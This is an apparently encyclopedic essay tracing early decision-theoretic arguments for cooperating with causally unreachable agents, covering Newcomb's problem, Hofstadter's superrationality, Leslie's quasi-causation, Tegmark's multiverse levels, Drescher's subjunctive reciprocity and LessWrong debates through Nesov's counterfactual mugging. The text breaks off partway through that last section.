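# Early Ideas of Cooperating with Agents in Other Universes, 2006 to 2017

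## The decision problems and the large universe behind the idea

Cooperation with agents in other universes is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how to choose well given what one wants and believes. Its defenders hold that you can have reason to help people or other beings whom you will never meet, signal to or affect, as long as they reason much as you do. They argue that your decision to help is correlated with theirs, and that everyone who reasons this way ends up better off. In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher used two of decision theory's standard puzzles in an account of ethics. From 2009, writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decisions, asked whether possible worlds could trade with each other, and in 2017 Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea into a research programme. By then the puzzles were decades old, as were some of the reasons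 for believing that people beyond our reach exist.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same game against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without conferring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners. The payoffs below come from *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of magazine columns by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985).

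| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $3 each | You get $0, the other $5 |
| **You defect** | You get $5, the other $0 | $1 each |

If the other player cooperates, you get $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If she defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more either way, so it "dominates" cooperating, and you can see this from your own payoffs alone. But she can reason the same way, and if you both defect, you each get $1 when you could each have had $3. The exact amounts don't matter, as long as defecting against a cooperator pays best, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating against a defector.

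If the other player is instead an exact copy of you who faces the same choice, they will necessarily do whatever you do, so the two outcomes in the table where only one player cooperates cannot happen. You each get $3 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect, and since you prefer $3, you should cooperate.

The case is hard because the dominance argument still applies. The copy is in another room, where nothing you do can affect him, and whichever move he makes, you get one or two dollars more by defecting. A defender of dominance can grant that you and the copy will never choose differently and still insist that someone who cooperated and got $3 *would have* got $5 by defecting. An opponent dismisses this counterfactual because a copy who cooperates while you defect is not a copy. They disagree about whether, when you imagine acting otherwise, you should hold fixed the copy's move or the match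 between his move and yours.

### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The physicist William Newcomb invented a second puzzle that divides people in the same way, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) introduced it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being that has been very good at predicting people's choices, including yours, offers you two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. Before you arrived, it predicted what you would choose. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. Do you take only the opaque box, or both?

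Evidential decision theory and causal decision theory give opposite answers. Both tell you to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the act with the highest total, but they use different probabilities. An evidential theorist uses the probability of each state of the world *given that* she performs the act. In effect, she asks how good it would be to learn that she had performed it. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the calculation for someone who is 95% sure that the prediction is correct. Taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an evidential theorist takes one box.

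A causal theorist uses the probability that a state *would* obtain if you performed the act. Your act cannot change the contents of the box, so that probability is the same whatever you do. If it is *x*, one box is worth 1,000,000*x* and two boxes are worth 1,000,000*x* + 1,000, which is more for every *x*. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out this version of the theory in 1978, following a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a letter six years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes "auspicious" from "efficacious" acts. Taking one box is auspicious but not efficacious, since it is a sign of a million dollars but does nothing to produce it.

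Both theories also apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If you think the other player will match your move with probability *p*, whichever move you make, then with the payoffs above the evidential value of cooperating is 3*p* and that of defecting is *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating has the higher value when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. An evidential theorist therefore cooperates with a copy of herself and with anyone similar enough, while a causal theorist defects against everyone, including her own copy.

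The usual case for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. David Lewis, defending two-boxing in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that the million is either already there or not, and that you never had a choice between taking it and leaving it. Schwarz's chapter compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than those in economy but did not get rich by flying business. It also supports two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the best for you. She would advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty.

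Evidential theorists also face awkward cases. Suppose smoking does no harm and a single gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, so on the evidential calculation you should give it up, although quitting would not protect you. Causal theorists often concede that a rational person who expected to meet Newcomb's predictor would do well to turn herself beforehand into the sort of person who takes one box, but they deny that taking one box is rational when the moment comes. This concession matters a good deal for the later discussions on the forums. Philosophers remain divided on the problem. In a 2020 survey of the profession, which the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

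In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argues that the resemblance between the two puzzles is no accident. He rewrites the prisoners' game with Newcomb's sums. Each prisoner may take or leave a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves his thousand. Each therefore faces much the same choice as in Newcomb's problem, because he can take a sure thousand and nothing he does now can affect whether he also gets a million. The only difference is that Newcomb's million depends on a prediction. But in Lewis's view the prediction need not come before the choice, and nobody need even think of it as a prediction, so long as the million depends on some process that could serve to predict what the prisoner does. The best such process would be to build a replica of him, put it in his position and watch what it does, and the other prisoner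 is already a rough replica.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem can be very inaccurate, and declining the thousand can still come out ahead. Let *a* be your confidence that the process predicts you correctly if you take the thousand, and *b* your confidence that it predicts you correctly if you decline. Declining is worth *b* million on average, and taking is worth (1 − *a*) million plus the thousand. If *r* is the ratio of the thousand to the million, declining is worth more when *a* + *b* is greater than 1 + *r*, or when the average of *a* and *b* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With Newcomb's sums, that threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Two ordinary people who are slightly alike can therefore face a Newcomb problem without a superhuman predictor.

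Lewis's argument doesn't support cooperation, though people who favour cooperation have relied on it ever since. He thought a prisoner should take the thousand however alike the two prisoners were and however sure they were of deciding alike. If he was right, his argument shows only that you must answer the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem the same way. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez dispute even that, arguing that the two problems differ significantly.

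### Reasoning alike

Hofstadter explored the same question through an experiment for his June 1983 *Scientific American* column. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. The magazine paid them real money, using the payoffs in the table above. If all twenty cooperated, each would get $57, and if all defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter told his friends that they were all about equally bright, forbade them to consult anyone, and asked for their reasons.

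Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Most defectors gave some form of the dominance argument. Robert Axelrod, whose work had shown how well cooperation does when players meet repeatedly, had no qualms about defecting because this game had only one round. Martin Gardner defected with regret, saying it was "like Newcomb's paradox". The cooperators gave Hofstadter little more comfort, because those he quotes had reasons other than his. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another man didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and a third had tossed a coin.

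Hofstadter had hoped that most players would choose C. He reasoned that if the puzzle has a rational answer, every rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So the rational players will all choose C or all choose D. Each prefers the outcome in which everyone chooses C, which pays $57, and so each cooperates. This holds even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table, because changing your mind changes what you should expect to find in the envelopes, though not what is in them. He called players *superrational* if they reason in this way and count on one another to do so.

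Superrational players who share a policy need not all act the same way. Hofstadter describes a variant in which a billion-dollar prize goes to one of twenty players only if she alone claims it. He has each player roll a twenty-sided die and send in her name only if it lands on one particular face. This gives the group a little under a 40% chance of producing exactly one winner, whereas nobody would win if all twenty claimed the prize.

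Superrationality failed its only test here as a prediction of what clever people do, though the test was weak. It involved twenty friends and one round, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed the players' rationality more. The argument that people *should* cooperate also has a gap, because even if all rational players reach the same answer, that answer need not be C. A causal theorist agrees that they reach the same answer, but says that it is D and that rational players get $19. A schoolchild works out that the answer to a division problem is 39 without asking which answer she would like the whole country to write down, but Hofstadter's players arrive at C much as if they had asked that question. Hofstadter partly saw the difficulty, and said that the word "choice" was misleading and that his letter "demanded reasoning". The LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* identifies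 that passage as the core insight of timeless decision theory, a later attempt to close the gap.

### Ensuring what you cannot cause

Hofstadter's players could have telephoned each other if he had allowed it. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (*Mind*, January 1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagined a counterpart who was much harder to reach. In his story, he crosses a plain, comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, presses his hand to it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and fully deterministic, and his double, reversed left to right, stands on the other side and moves exactly as he does. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, the double throws a stone at the same instant and kills another.

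Leslie accepts that his double, in the other half of the universe, throws the second stone himself, just as the double runs from a snake out of his own fear and not Leslie's. But by throwing his own stone, Leslie can ensure that the second bird dies. He argues that this is more than having evidence of its death, because if he were to throw, the double would too. He calls this relation "quasi-causing", a word he admits is ugly. The double equally quasi-causes Leslie's throw. Leslie thinks quasi-causing is "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

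This is an early printed case of acting for the sake of an effect in a place one's actions don't reach, although the two halves do interact. Leslie can see his double and bruise himself against him, but his action cannot cause the double's decisions, and the argument requires only this causal independence.

Leslie used quasi-causation to argue directly against Lewis. He imagined that Newcomb's predictor runs a fast computer model of you. Your choice quasi-causes the model's earlier choice, which then fills or empties the box by ordinary causation, so he concluded that you should take one box. Against the dominance argument, he imagined an actor across the table who tries to imitate whichever button you push and nearly always succeeds. The four-cell table would still seem to show that defecting does better in every column, but only a fool would follow it. This parallel is weaker than he thought.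 A causal theorist applies dominance only where your act has no influence on which column you end up in, and the actor watches what you do, so the causal theorist would never have applied it there. In Newcomb's problem, whether quasi-causation should count as influence is what is in dispute.

He did see the problem with the smoking gene, and he limited quasi-causation in a way that an evidential theorist doesn't. On his view, your behaviour can quasi-cause similar behaviour in someone with a similar nature, but not the shared nature itself, so your smoking would not quasi-cause your twin's disease. He illustrates this limit more than he argues for it, but it preserves the conclusion most readers want in the copy case without the one they don't want about smoking.

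Perfect doubles do not exist on Earth, and Leslie spent much of the article on imperfect ones. He notes that when defecting against a cooperator adds only one minute to a million minutes of freedom, Lewis's formula requires a reliability of only 0.5000005. He thought that a voter might quasi-cause hundreds of like-minded Democrats to get out of bed and vote, along with some Republicans who are similarly diligent but want the opposite result. He also held that the responsibility does not shrink as more people share it, and that someone tempted to murder may have "some quasi-causal grip" on similar people in the same position centuries earlier or later. The article does not include an exchange. The double wants a dead bird because Leslie does, and neither gives up anything for the other.

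### Where unreachable agents might exist

Several theories in physics imply that real counterparts exist much farther away than Leslie's double. In *Parallel Universes*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2003) sorted parallel universes into levels. He stressed in a later survey, *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark 2009), that they are "not a theory, but a prediction of certain theories", so whether to believe in them depends on whether to believe those theories.

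The simplest of these requires only that space be infinite, that matter fill it fairly evenly, and that starting conditions vary at random from place to place. Every possible arrangement of matter then occurs somewhere. Tegmark estimated that a region the size of the observable universe has room for about 10^115 protons. Each slot is either full or empty, which allows 2^(10^115) arrangements. Because that number is finite, arrangements must repeat in an infinite space. He put the nearest exact copy of you at roughly 10^(10^29) metres away, but thought the true distance was probably shorter because planets and evolution produce people far more often than chance would. Near-copies, and strangers who face comparable choices, would be more common still. Light from such places has not had time to reach us, and never will if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

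Inflation, a burst of rapid stretching in the early universe, adds more. In the versions that cosmologists call eternal, the stretching stops in some regions and continues in others without end. Each region where it stops becomes a bubble that is infinite inside and may have different physical constants. The space between bubbles grows so fast that even a traveller at the speed of light would never reach the next one.

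Quantum mechanics suggests another kind of unreachable place. If its equations hold without exception, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of history, as Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s. Tegmark observes that these Everett branches add no new kinds of history to those that infinite space already contains.

Observations can set a minimum size for space but cannot show that it is infinite, though Tegmark judged the infinite-space level "uncontroversial" in 2003. Everett's reading of quantum mechanics is one interpretation among several, and the bubble universes depend on particular models of inflation.

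In each of these theories the distant agents exist, so helping them makes somebody better off. But if an ordinary coin landed heads yesterday and there is only one history, the world in which it landed tails is merely possible, and nobody lives there to benefit. Reasons to cooperate with a copy in a remote galaxy therefore do not automatically extend to a person who merely could have existed, and extending them requires a further argument. Tegmark's most speculative level would remove much of the difference, because it supposes that every mathematical structure exists physically. Even without that assumption, the line between the real and the merely possible can depend on unsettled physics. If the coin was a quantum one and Everett was right, the people who saw tails are as real as those who saw heads.

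## Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity as a basis for ethics, 2006 to 2010

Unlike Leslie's thrower and his double, the players in Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) make sacrifices that benefit others. Each does so because others in a similar position would then do the same. Drescher thought that this reasoning, followed far enough, leads to something very like the Golden Rule.

Drescher had already written a book on artificial intelligence, *Made-Up Minds*. In *Good and Real* he tried to show that consciousness, choice and ethics can exist in a purely mechanical universe. The last third of the book concerns choice and ethics, according to a July 2006 review by Tom Clark of the Center for Naturalism. The ethical argument is in chapter 7, "Deriving Ought from Is". Drescher went through its main steps again in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at the 2009 Singularity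 Summit, a conference about advanced AI. He said he had no formal theory, only intuitions about the answers a good theory would have to give.

### Choosing when everything is already settled

Drescher argues that acting still has a point even if the universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at any moment fixes everything that comes later. He describes a simulated world run by a program that settles every event in advance. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it went one way and fall if it went the other, so it goes for the fruit. Although it was already settled that the agent would not fall, the agent avoids the cliff because of its own reasoning about what would happen there.

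Drescher defines choice as just this process of working out what would be the case if you took each action and then picking the one whose result you prefer. People object that such an agent doesn't really choose, because the outcome was already fixed. Drescher replies in the book that you might as well say a motor doesn't really exert force because its motion was already fixed. Drescher's slogan is that "inalterability does not imply futility". An agent that chooses will also do better than one that acts at random or gives up, so evolution would tend to produce agents that choose.

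A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because the agent's movement causes it to get the fruit. But she would reject the next step, where Drescher argues that you can sensibly act for the sake of things your action doesn't cause.

### The raised hand and the two boxes

Drescher imagines wishing, on a whim, that the state of the whole universe a billion years ago had been one from which the laws of physics lead to his right hand being up now. If he raises his hand, the universe was in such a state. If he would rather it hadn't been, he can keep his hand down. His choice doesn't change the past, and it doesn't cause it either, since causes come before their effects. But he can't sensibly raise his hand while expecting the past not to match. He concludes that he has as much choice about this fact of the distant past as he has about his hand.

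In the book, Drescher calls the link between raising the hand and the ancient state a *subjunctive* means-end relation. An action is a means to an end in this sense if the end would be the case if you acted and not otherwise, whether or not the action causes it. The familiar examples are causal, but raising the hand is a non-causal means.

The example depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine acting differently. Drescher lets the past vary along with the act. In David Lewis's account of "what would be the case if", which Drescher mentions but doubts is the right one for making choices, the past stays roughly as it was until just before the act, and a tiny breach of the laws of nature allows the act to differ. On that account, the universe of a billion years ago would have been the same whatever Drescher did with his hand. A commenter on the published transcript raised a smaller objection.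 Determinism rules out the *combination* of this past, these laws and a different action, but it doesn't follow that the action itself couldn't have been different. The commenter thought, correctly, that the main argument survives this objection.

Drescher then applies the reasoning from the raised-hand example to Newcomb's problem. His predictor takes a detailed snapshot of your surroundings a few minutes before you choose and simulates them faster than real time. If you take only the opaque box, the world at the time of the snapshot was in a state that leads to that choice, so the simulation will have predicted it and the box will contain the million. Your choice is therefore a subjunctive means to the million. You can take one box for the sake of the million even though the box is already sealed, just as Drescher could raise his hand for the sake of a fact about the distant past.

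Two-boxers say that the set-up penalizes rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that the exam candidate doesn't know how the examiner marks, but you know exactly how the predictor fills the box and can take that into account. This is a fair reply to the complaint, but it doesn't answer Lewis's reason for taking both boxes, which is that their contents are already fixed.

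Drescher goes further, with a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the large box, and puts the million there only if you would then leave the thousand. Drescher says you should leave the thousand even when you can see the million. If you were to take both, he argues, the million would not be there, although it is there and can't vanish. He admits that this is too counterintuitive to defend in a short talk, but points out that people who disagree with him never get to see the million.

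Drescher disagrees with ordinary evidential decision theorists, as well as causal ones, about the transparent boxes. Once an evidential theorist has seen the million, taking the thousand too is no longer bad news, so she takes both boxes. Drescher's chooser disregards what she can see and asks what would be the case if she acted otherwise. In the book he described his view as "a modified evidentialist theory", and this is one case where the modification matters. A causal theorist can again say that people are better off *being* the kind of person who leaves the thousand, while denying that it's rational to leave it once the million is in view. The ethical argument is open to the same dispute because it uses the transparent version.

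### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Golden Rule

In Drescher's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. This is equivalent to giving each player a dollar that they can give up so that the other receives $99. Drescher assumes that both players care only about their own winnings in this single round, that both can find the correct answer, and that each knows this about the other.

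A player who considers only what she can cause will keep her dollar, and so will her opponent. Drescher's player reasons that any correct solver of the problem would choose as she does, including her opponent. If she were to cooperate, he would too, and if she were to defect, so would he. She can predict his choice as she could predict his answer to a sum, by working it out herself. She can't cause his cooperation, but she cooperates for the sake of it. The argument doesn't require a superhuman predictor or strict determinism, only that people be predictable enough for competent reasoners to anticipate each other, as they routinely do.

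Drescher's argument is close to Hofstadter's superrationality, but Drescher gives a reason, which Hofstadter lacked, for picking the answer he would like every player to reach. If the other player's move depends subjunctively on yours, your best move is the one you would prefer both of you to make. The difficulty remains, though, because the "correct" move is whichever one maximizes a player's expected payoff, and that depends on which kind of counterfactual she uses. With Lewis's counterfactuals, both players still solve the problem correctly, and both defect.

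The dilemma has only two players, and each benefits the other, but morality includes helping people who can't help us in return. Drescher then extends the argument to cases where the person who benefits from your cooperation is not the person whose cooperation benefits you. Your decision whether to help one person may correspond to somebody else's decision whether to help you.

Suppose you find a wallet in a town you will never visit again, and its owner will never learn who you are. (The example is not Drescher's.) Other people may find your wallet and face the same choice. If keeping the money is right for you, it's right for them too. According to Drescher, this gives you a reason to return the wallet even if you have no influence on those people and they never hear what you did. You have this reason even if a stranger already returned your own wallet last year. Drescher needs the transparent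 boxes for this last claim, because there too you act for the sake of something you already have.

A reader who recommended the book on the forums reported that Drescher calls this *subjunctive reciprocity* and contrasts the causal egoist's question, "What's in it for me?", with "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" Parents ask children the second question, and children often reply, reasonably, that the others won't find out. On Drescher's account that doesn't matter, because the question is about what people in a similar position would do if you acted this way, and the answer gives you a reason of your own to behave well.

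Drescher connects this to Kant's categorical imperative, which commands you to act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow. Kant based the command on reason alone and denied moral worth to actions done out of self-interest, whereas Drescher bases his version on self-interest, which Clark calls "enlightened". In the 2009 talk, Drescher said that cooperating can cause net harm to your own interests, but also that the choice is "ultimately grounded in your own goals". These claims can both be true if the harm includes only what your act causes, while the choice also takes into account what others would do if you cooperated.

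Drescher's version avoids a standard difficulty for Kant's categorical imperative. Under Kant's, you can describe your principle so narrowly that it covers only you ("people with my fingerprints may keep wallets"). If what matters is whose decisions actually correlate with yours, you can't narrow the group by rewording the principle. Other people who are tempted to keep a wallet and make up excuses for it are reasoning much as you are, whatever the excuse.

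Drescher's argument assumes players who are perfectly rational and know this about each other. Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, similarly wanted players to recognize that their dilemma was symmetric and that the others were equally able. Real people are not perfectly rational, and Drescher hoped that a weaker link between imperfect reasoners would be enough, but he said he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of the problem.

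If helping costs you *c*, being helped is worth *b*, and the relevant other person's choice matches yours with probability *p*, then on evidential reasoning helping has the higher expected value when (2*p* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. With Drescher's payoffs, *p* needs to be only a little over 50.5%. But the formula assumes that *p* is the same whichever choice you make. If you think that most people return wallets whatever you do, keeping one is little evidence about their choices, so you have less reason to return it.

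### Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer

Drescher's players care only about their own money. Real people usually care about more than that, so when they say they would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it's hard to tell whether they were persuaded by an argument about correlated choices or were just being decent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to remove decency as a motive in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on 3 September 2008.

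Yudkowsky objected to the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma because most people would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. They sympathize with the other prisoner and care about fairness, so their real payoffs differ from those in the table, and they only have to work out whether the other player feels the same way. Yudkowsky thought that telling them to pretend to be completely selfish doesn't help, because people can't do that on instruction, any more than they can pretend to be a machine that wants only paperclips.

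He therefore gave the human side something that it would be wrong to be generous with. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce substance S only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, an artificial agent that wants nothing but paperclips and can make them out of substance S. The payoffs are these:

| | The maximizer cooperates | The maximizer defects |
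|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with our payoffs counted in billions of lives and the maximizer's in paperclips. But hardly anyone feels that it would be unkind to leave the maximizer without its two paperclips, and defecting against a cooperator would save a billion more people, so sympathy is now a reason to defect. We can't make a side deal either, because the maximizer cares only about the paperclips in its own universe, so it would gain nothing if we made some here and lose nothing if we melted them down.

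Both sides would still rather have two billion lives and two paperclips than one billion lives and one paperclip. Yudkowsky thought that rational agents could sometimes reach mutual cooperation in a single round, but he argued that no one can judge whether such agents should cooperate while still finding mutual cooperation attractive in itself.

Some commenters said they would defect. Another argued that the maximizer is a rational agent with different goals, and that two agents who are good at achieving their goals should end up at mutual cooperation. A third doubted that very capable agents would generally mirror each other's decisions, and thought this would require many more conditions. A reader in the same discussion brought up Drescher's chapter as a defence, not based on sympathy, of cooperating in a single round.

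The paperclip maximizer is a hard test for that chapter. Drescher's argument requires only that the other player solve the same problem competently, and the maximizer can do that. So if the argument is sound, we have the same kind of reason to cooperate with the maximizer as with a neighbour, though we should want to be surer that its choice will match ours. With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours cooperating only if the probability of a match is above 75%, and that is a lot of confidence to place in the reasoning of an alien machine when a billion lives depend on it. Few people would call sharing the cure with it a moral duty, which raises a doubt about whether Drescher's conclusion is morality or only a good way for agents with any goals to get more of what they want.

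### Is the dilemma really like Newcomb's problem?

Drescher uses the lesson of Newcomb's problem to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the jacket of *Good and Real* calls "arguably reducible" to Newcomb's problem. Lewis had gone further and claimed that the two problems are the same. Woodward rejected Lewis's claim in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006), published the same year as Drescher's book.

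Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography and one of the main contributors to these discussions, raised a separate objection on LessWrong in 2009. He had come to accept one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but not cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. He thought chapter 7 overlooked an important difference between the two problems, and he called this omission a fatal flaw.

Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ in their incentives. Newcomb's predictor gains nothing if you are unpredictable, and you can't profit by outthinking it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best if she defects while the other cooperates. A player who has concluded that correct solvers cooperate therefore has a motive to keep thinking, in case a further step of reasoning lets her defect while her opponent still cooperates. If both players find such a step, they both defect and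 are back to getting a dollar each.

Yudkowsky replied that the incentives do differ and may complicate the logic of the problem, but he suggested counting the decision to spend effort looking for a way to defect as a defection, or as a defection with some probability. If you search, players like you also search, and you should expect to face one of them. That seems right for exact copies, who will search equally hard and find the same things. It's less convincing for two people who are only roughly alike, since one may find an excuse that the other misses, and each may hope to be the one who finds it. Drescher's idealized players can't have that hope, because he stipulates that both find the correct answer.

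Another thought experiment from LessWrong raises the same problem. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs then play a single round against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer's reward is her own AI's score. If it is reasonable for the designers to defect against each other, it is reasonable for each to build an AI that defects, however persuasive an AI might find Drescher's argument. Whether the AIs should cooperate therefore depends on whether the designers' choices are linked, which is the question Drescher needed to settle.

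### Is a subjunctive link more than a correlation?

Peter McCluskey reviewed the book on his blog in April 2009. He agreed with Drescher's conclusions but didn't find the reasoning convincing. He described the subjunctive relation as halfway between causation and correlation, and he couldn't see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it was really causation.

Either answer raises a problem for Drescher. If the relation is only a correlation, he needs to explain why you shouldn't give up smoking in a case where smoking is harmless but smokers tend to have a bad gene. His example of the raised hand doesn't help, because in it the whole past varies with the act, and the past includes your genes. He needs a relation that connects your choice to a stranger's matching choice but doesn't connect your smoking to your genes. If the relation is causation, a causal theorist can accept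 his conclusions without any new kind of means.

McCluskey preferred to call this relation causation. He thought that taking one box *causes* the predictor to put the money there, because you make the choice before you notice that it has become irrevocable. Drescher discusses a similar case, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. By the time you would have to drink it, you already have the money or you don't. You can win only if what you settle tonight carries through to tomorrow. McCluskey believed that Drescher came close to the causal view here, almost finding a better answer than subjunctive relations, and then backed away from it.

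An early choice explains Newcomb's problem well, because the predictor examines you, so whatever settles your choice beforehand can affect what is in the box. McCluskey wanted to extend this explanation to superrationality and morality through "counterintuitive types of causality", but it's harder to see how it would work there. The person who finds your wallet hasn't examined you. If someone is so far away that light has never passed between you, you could never have chosen early enough to affect her choice. At most, something in your common past shaped you both. If all of Drescher's links were causal in McCluskey's sense, Drescher's ethics would cover only people who can read your character.

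Drescher acknowledged to the Summit audience that a fully convincing case would need a theory of the "would be-if" relation, which he hadn't presented, and he hoped that Yudkowsky and others were converging on a more rigorous one. On LessWrong, Wei Dai wrote that he too had been unable to make sense of the relation. He was worried that neither causal nor evidential decision theorists had bothered to answer Drescher, whose book had almost no citations. Yudkowsky was not at all worried about the philosophers' silence, but he agreed that Drescher's account was partial progress rather than a well-defined solution, and he doubted that Drescher would disagree.

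### How much "ought" can decision theory supply?

Yudkowsky was sympathetic to nearly all of the preceding argument but had another reservation. He wrote that he had talked with Drescher at length and thought Drescher was trying to derive "way too much 'ought'" from decision theory, even believing that it yields morality itself. He still called *Good and Real* the best book there was for reductionists.

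The paperclip maximizer helps show what he may have had in mind. Decision theory takes your goals as given. Two paperclip maximizers that followed Drescher's reasoning would cooperate faithfully with each other, though neither would care about anyone. In the same way, a cruel person who reasons as Drescher recommends has a reason to refrain from cruelty only to the extent that others like him might otherwise be cruel to him or to whatever he cares about.

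Subjunctive reciprocity doesn't easily explain our duties to some of those we seem to owe the most. It can support looking after infants, since you were once an infant and somebody decided whether to look after you. This is the transparent-box argument again, with your upbringing in place of the million dollars. But no one who makes choices was ever a battery hen, so a decision to treat hens well doesn't correspond to any decision that could benefit the person making it, unless she already cares about hens.

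Drescher could reply that he promised only to explain why a self-interested agent should sometimes make sacrifices to help others, not to recover every moral intuition. He told his audience in 2009 that such a derivation would be useful for deciding whether and how to build very powerful AI, and what values it might have. For that purpose, a reason that applies to agents whatever their goals is valuable even if it falls short of morality.

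Silas Barta, another LessWrong contributor, used Drescher's links in 2010 to explain moral feelings. The title of his post, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, refers to a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who can tell whether you are lying will take you to town only if you will pay him once you get there. Paying gains you nothing once you arrive, but someone who wouldn't pay at that point would have died in the desert.

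Barta argued that our ancestors passed through many such filters, and that the survivors were disposed to carry out acts of this kind even when they no longer stood to benefit. He thought we experience this disposition as a sense that we *should* do something, whether or not we do it.

Barta explains why people feel obligations, while Drescher gives a reason to honour them. Barta's explanation also relies on ordinary causes, because the driver reads your face and then decides. Evolution can favour honesty towards people who can detect dishonesty, but it cannot favour kindness that benefits nobody nearby, so Barta's account gives little support to extending Drescher's reasons to people who could never observe us.

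Wei Dai reported on LessWrong that Drescher had told him he now regarded as inadequate both the decision theory in *Good and Real* and a newer approach he called "meta-circular", and was rethinking the matter from the beginning. Drescher apparently found updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's own proposal to follow whatever policy looks best before you have observed anything, more promising but perhaps not right either. This account is second-hand and covers only the decision theory behind the ethical argument, so it leaves open whether Drescher had also given up the ethics.

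### Other worlds in the same book

*Good and Real* also has a long defence of Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in a chapter called "Quantum Certainty". Clark and McCluskey both discuss it in their reviews, but neither connects it with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Drescher uses Everett's interpretation to defend determinism. If the wave function never collapses, the branching universe as a whole evolves without randomness, and he can then ask what room that leaves for choice. According to one LessWrong reader, he also argues late in the book that existence is a useless concept and that other possible universes are just as real as ours.

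Drescher never applied this argument to other Everett branches. In his 2009 talk, the people whose choices correspond to yours are ordinary people who can more or less predict one another. But the argument doesn't require that the people who benefit you be the ones you help, that you can influence them, or that they ever learn what you did. Someone in another branch, who shares your past up to the moment the branches split, fits the argument at least as well as the stranger who finds your wallet, and probably reasons much more like you.

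## The proposal that possible worlds can trade with each other, 2009

Drescher's argument seems to cover people in other branches, who do exist if Everett was right. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked whether you could have reason to give something up for the sake of a world that never came about. He started with a puzzle about one person and a coin. By June he was claiming that possible worlds can trade with each other, and that such a trade might bring humanity back after an AI had wiped it out.

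### Counterfactual Mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009) describes a puzzle about Omega, the forum's stock name for a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and asks you for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again. The puzzle is whether to pay.

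Once the coin has landed, paying looks senseless, because you lose $100 and nothing else changes. But you can also compare paying and refusing as policies, as you would have before the toss. Refusing gets you nothing either way, while paying loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time, which is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 on average. If you had known about the game in advance, you would have wanted to commit yourself to paying, perhaps by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. You didn't know, so only your own reasoning when Omega asks can make you pay.

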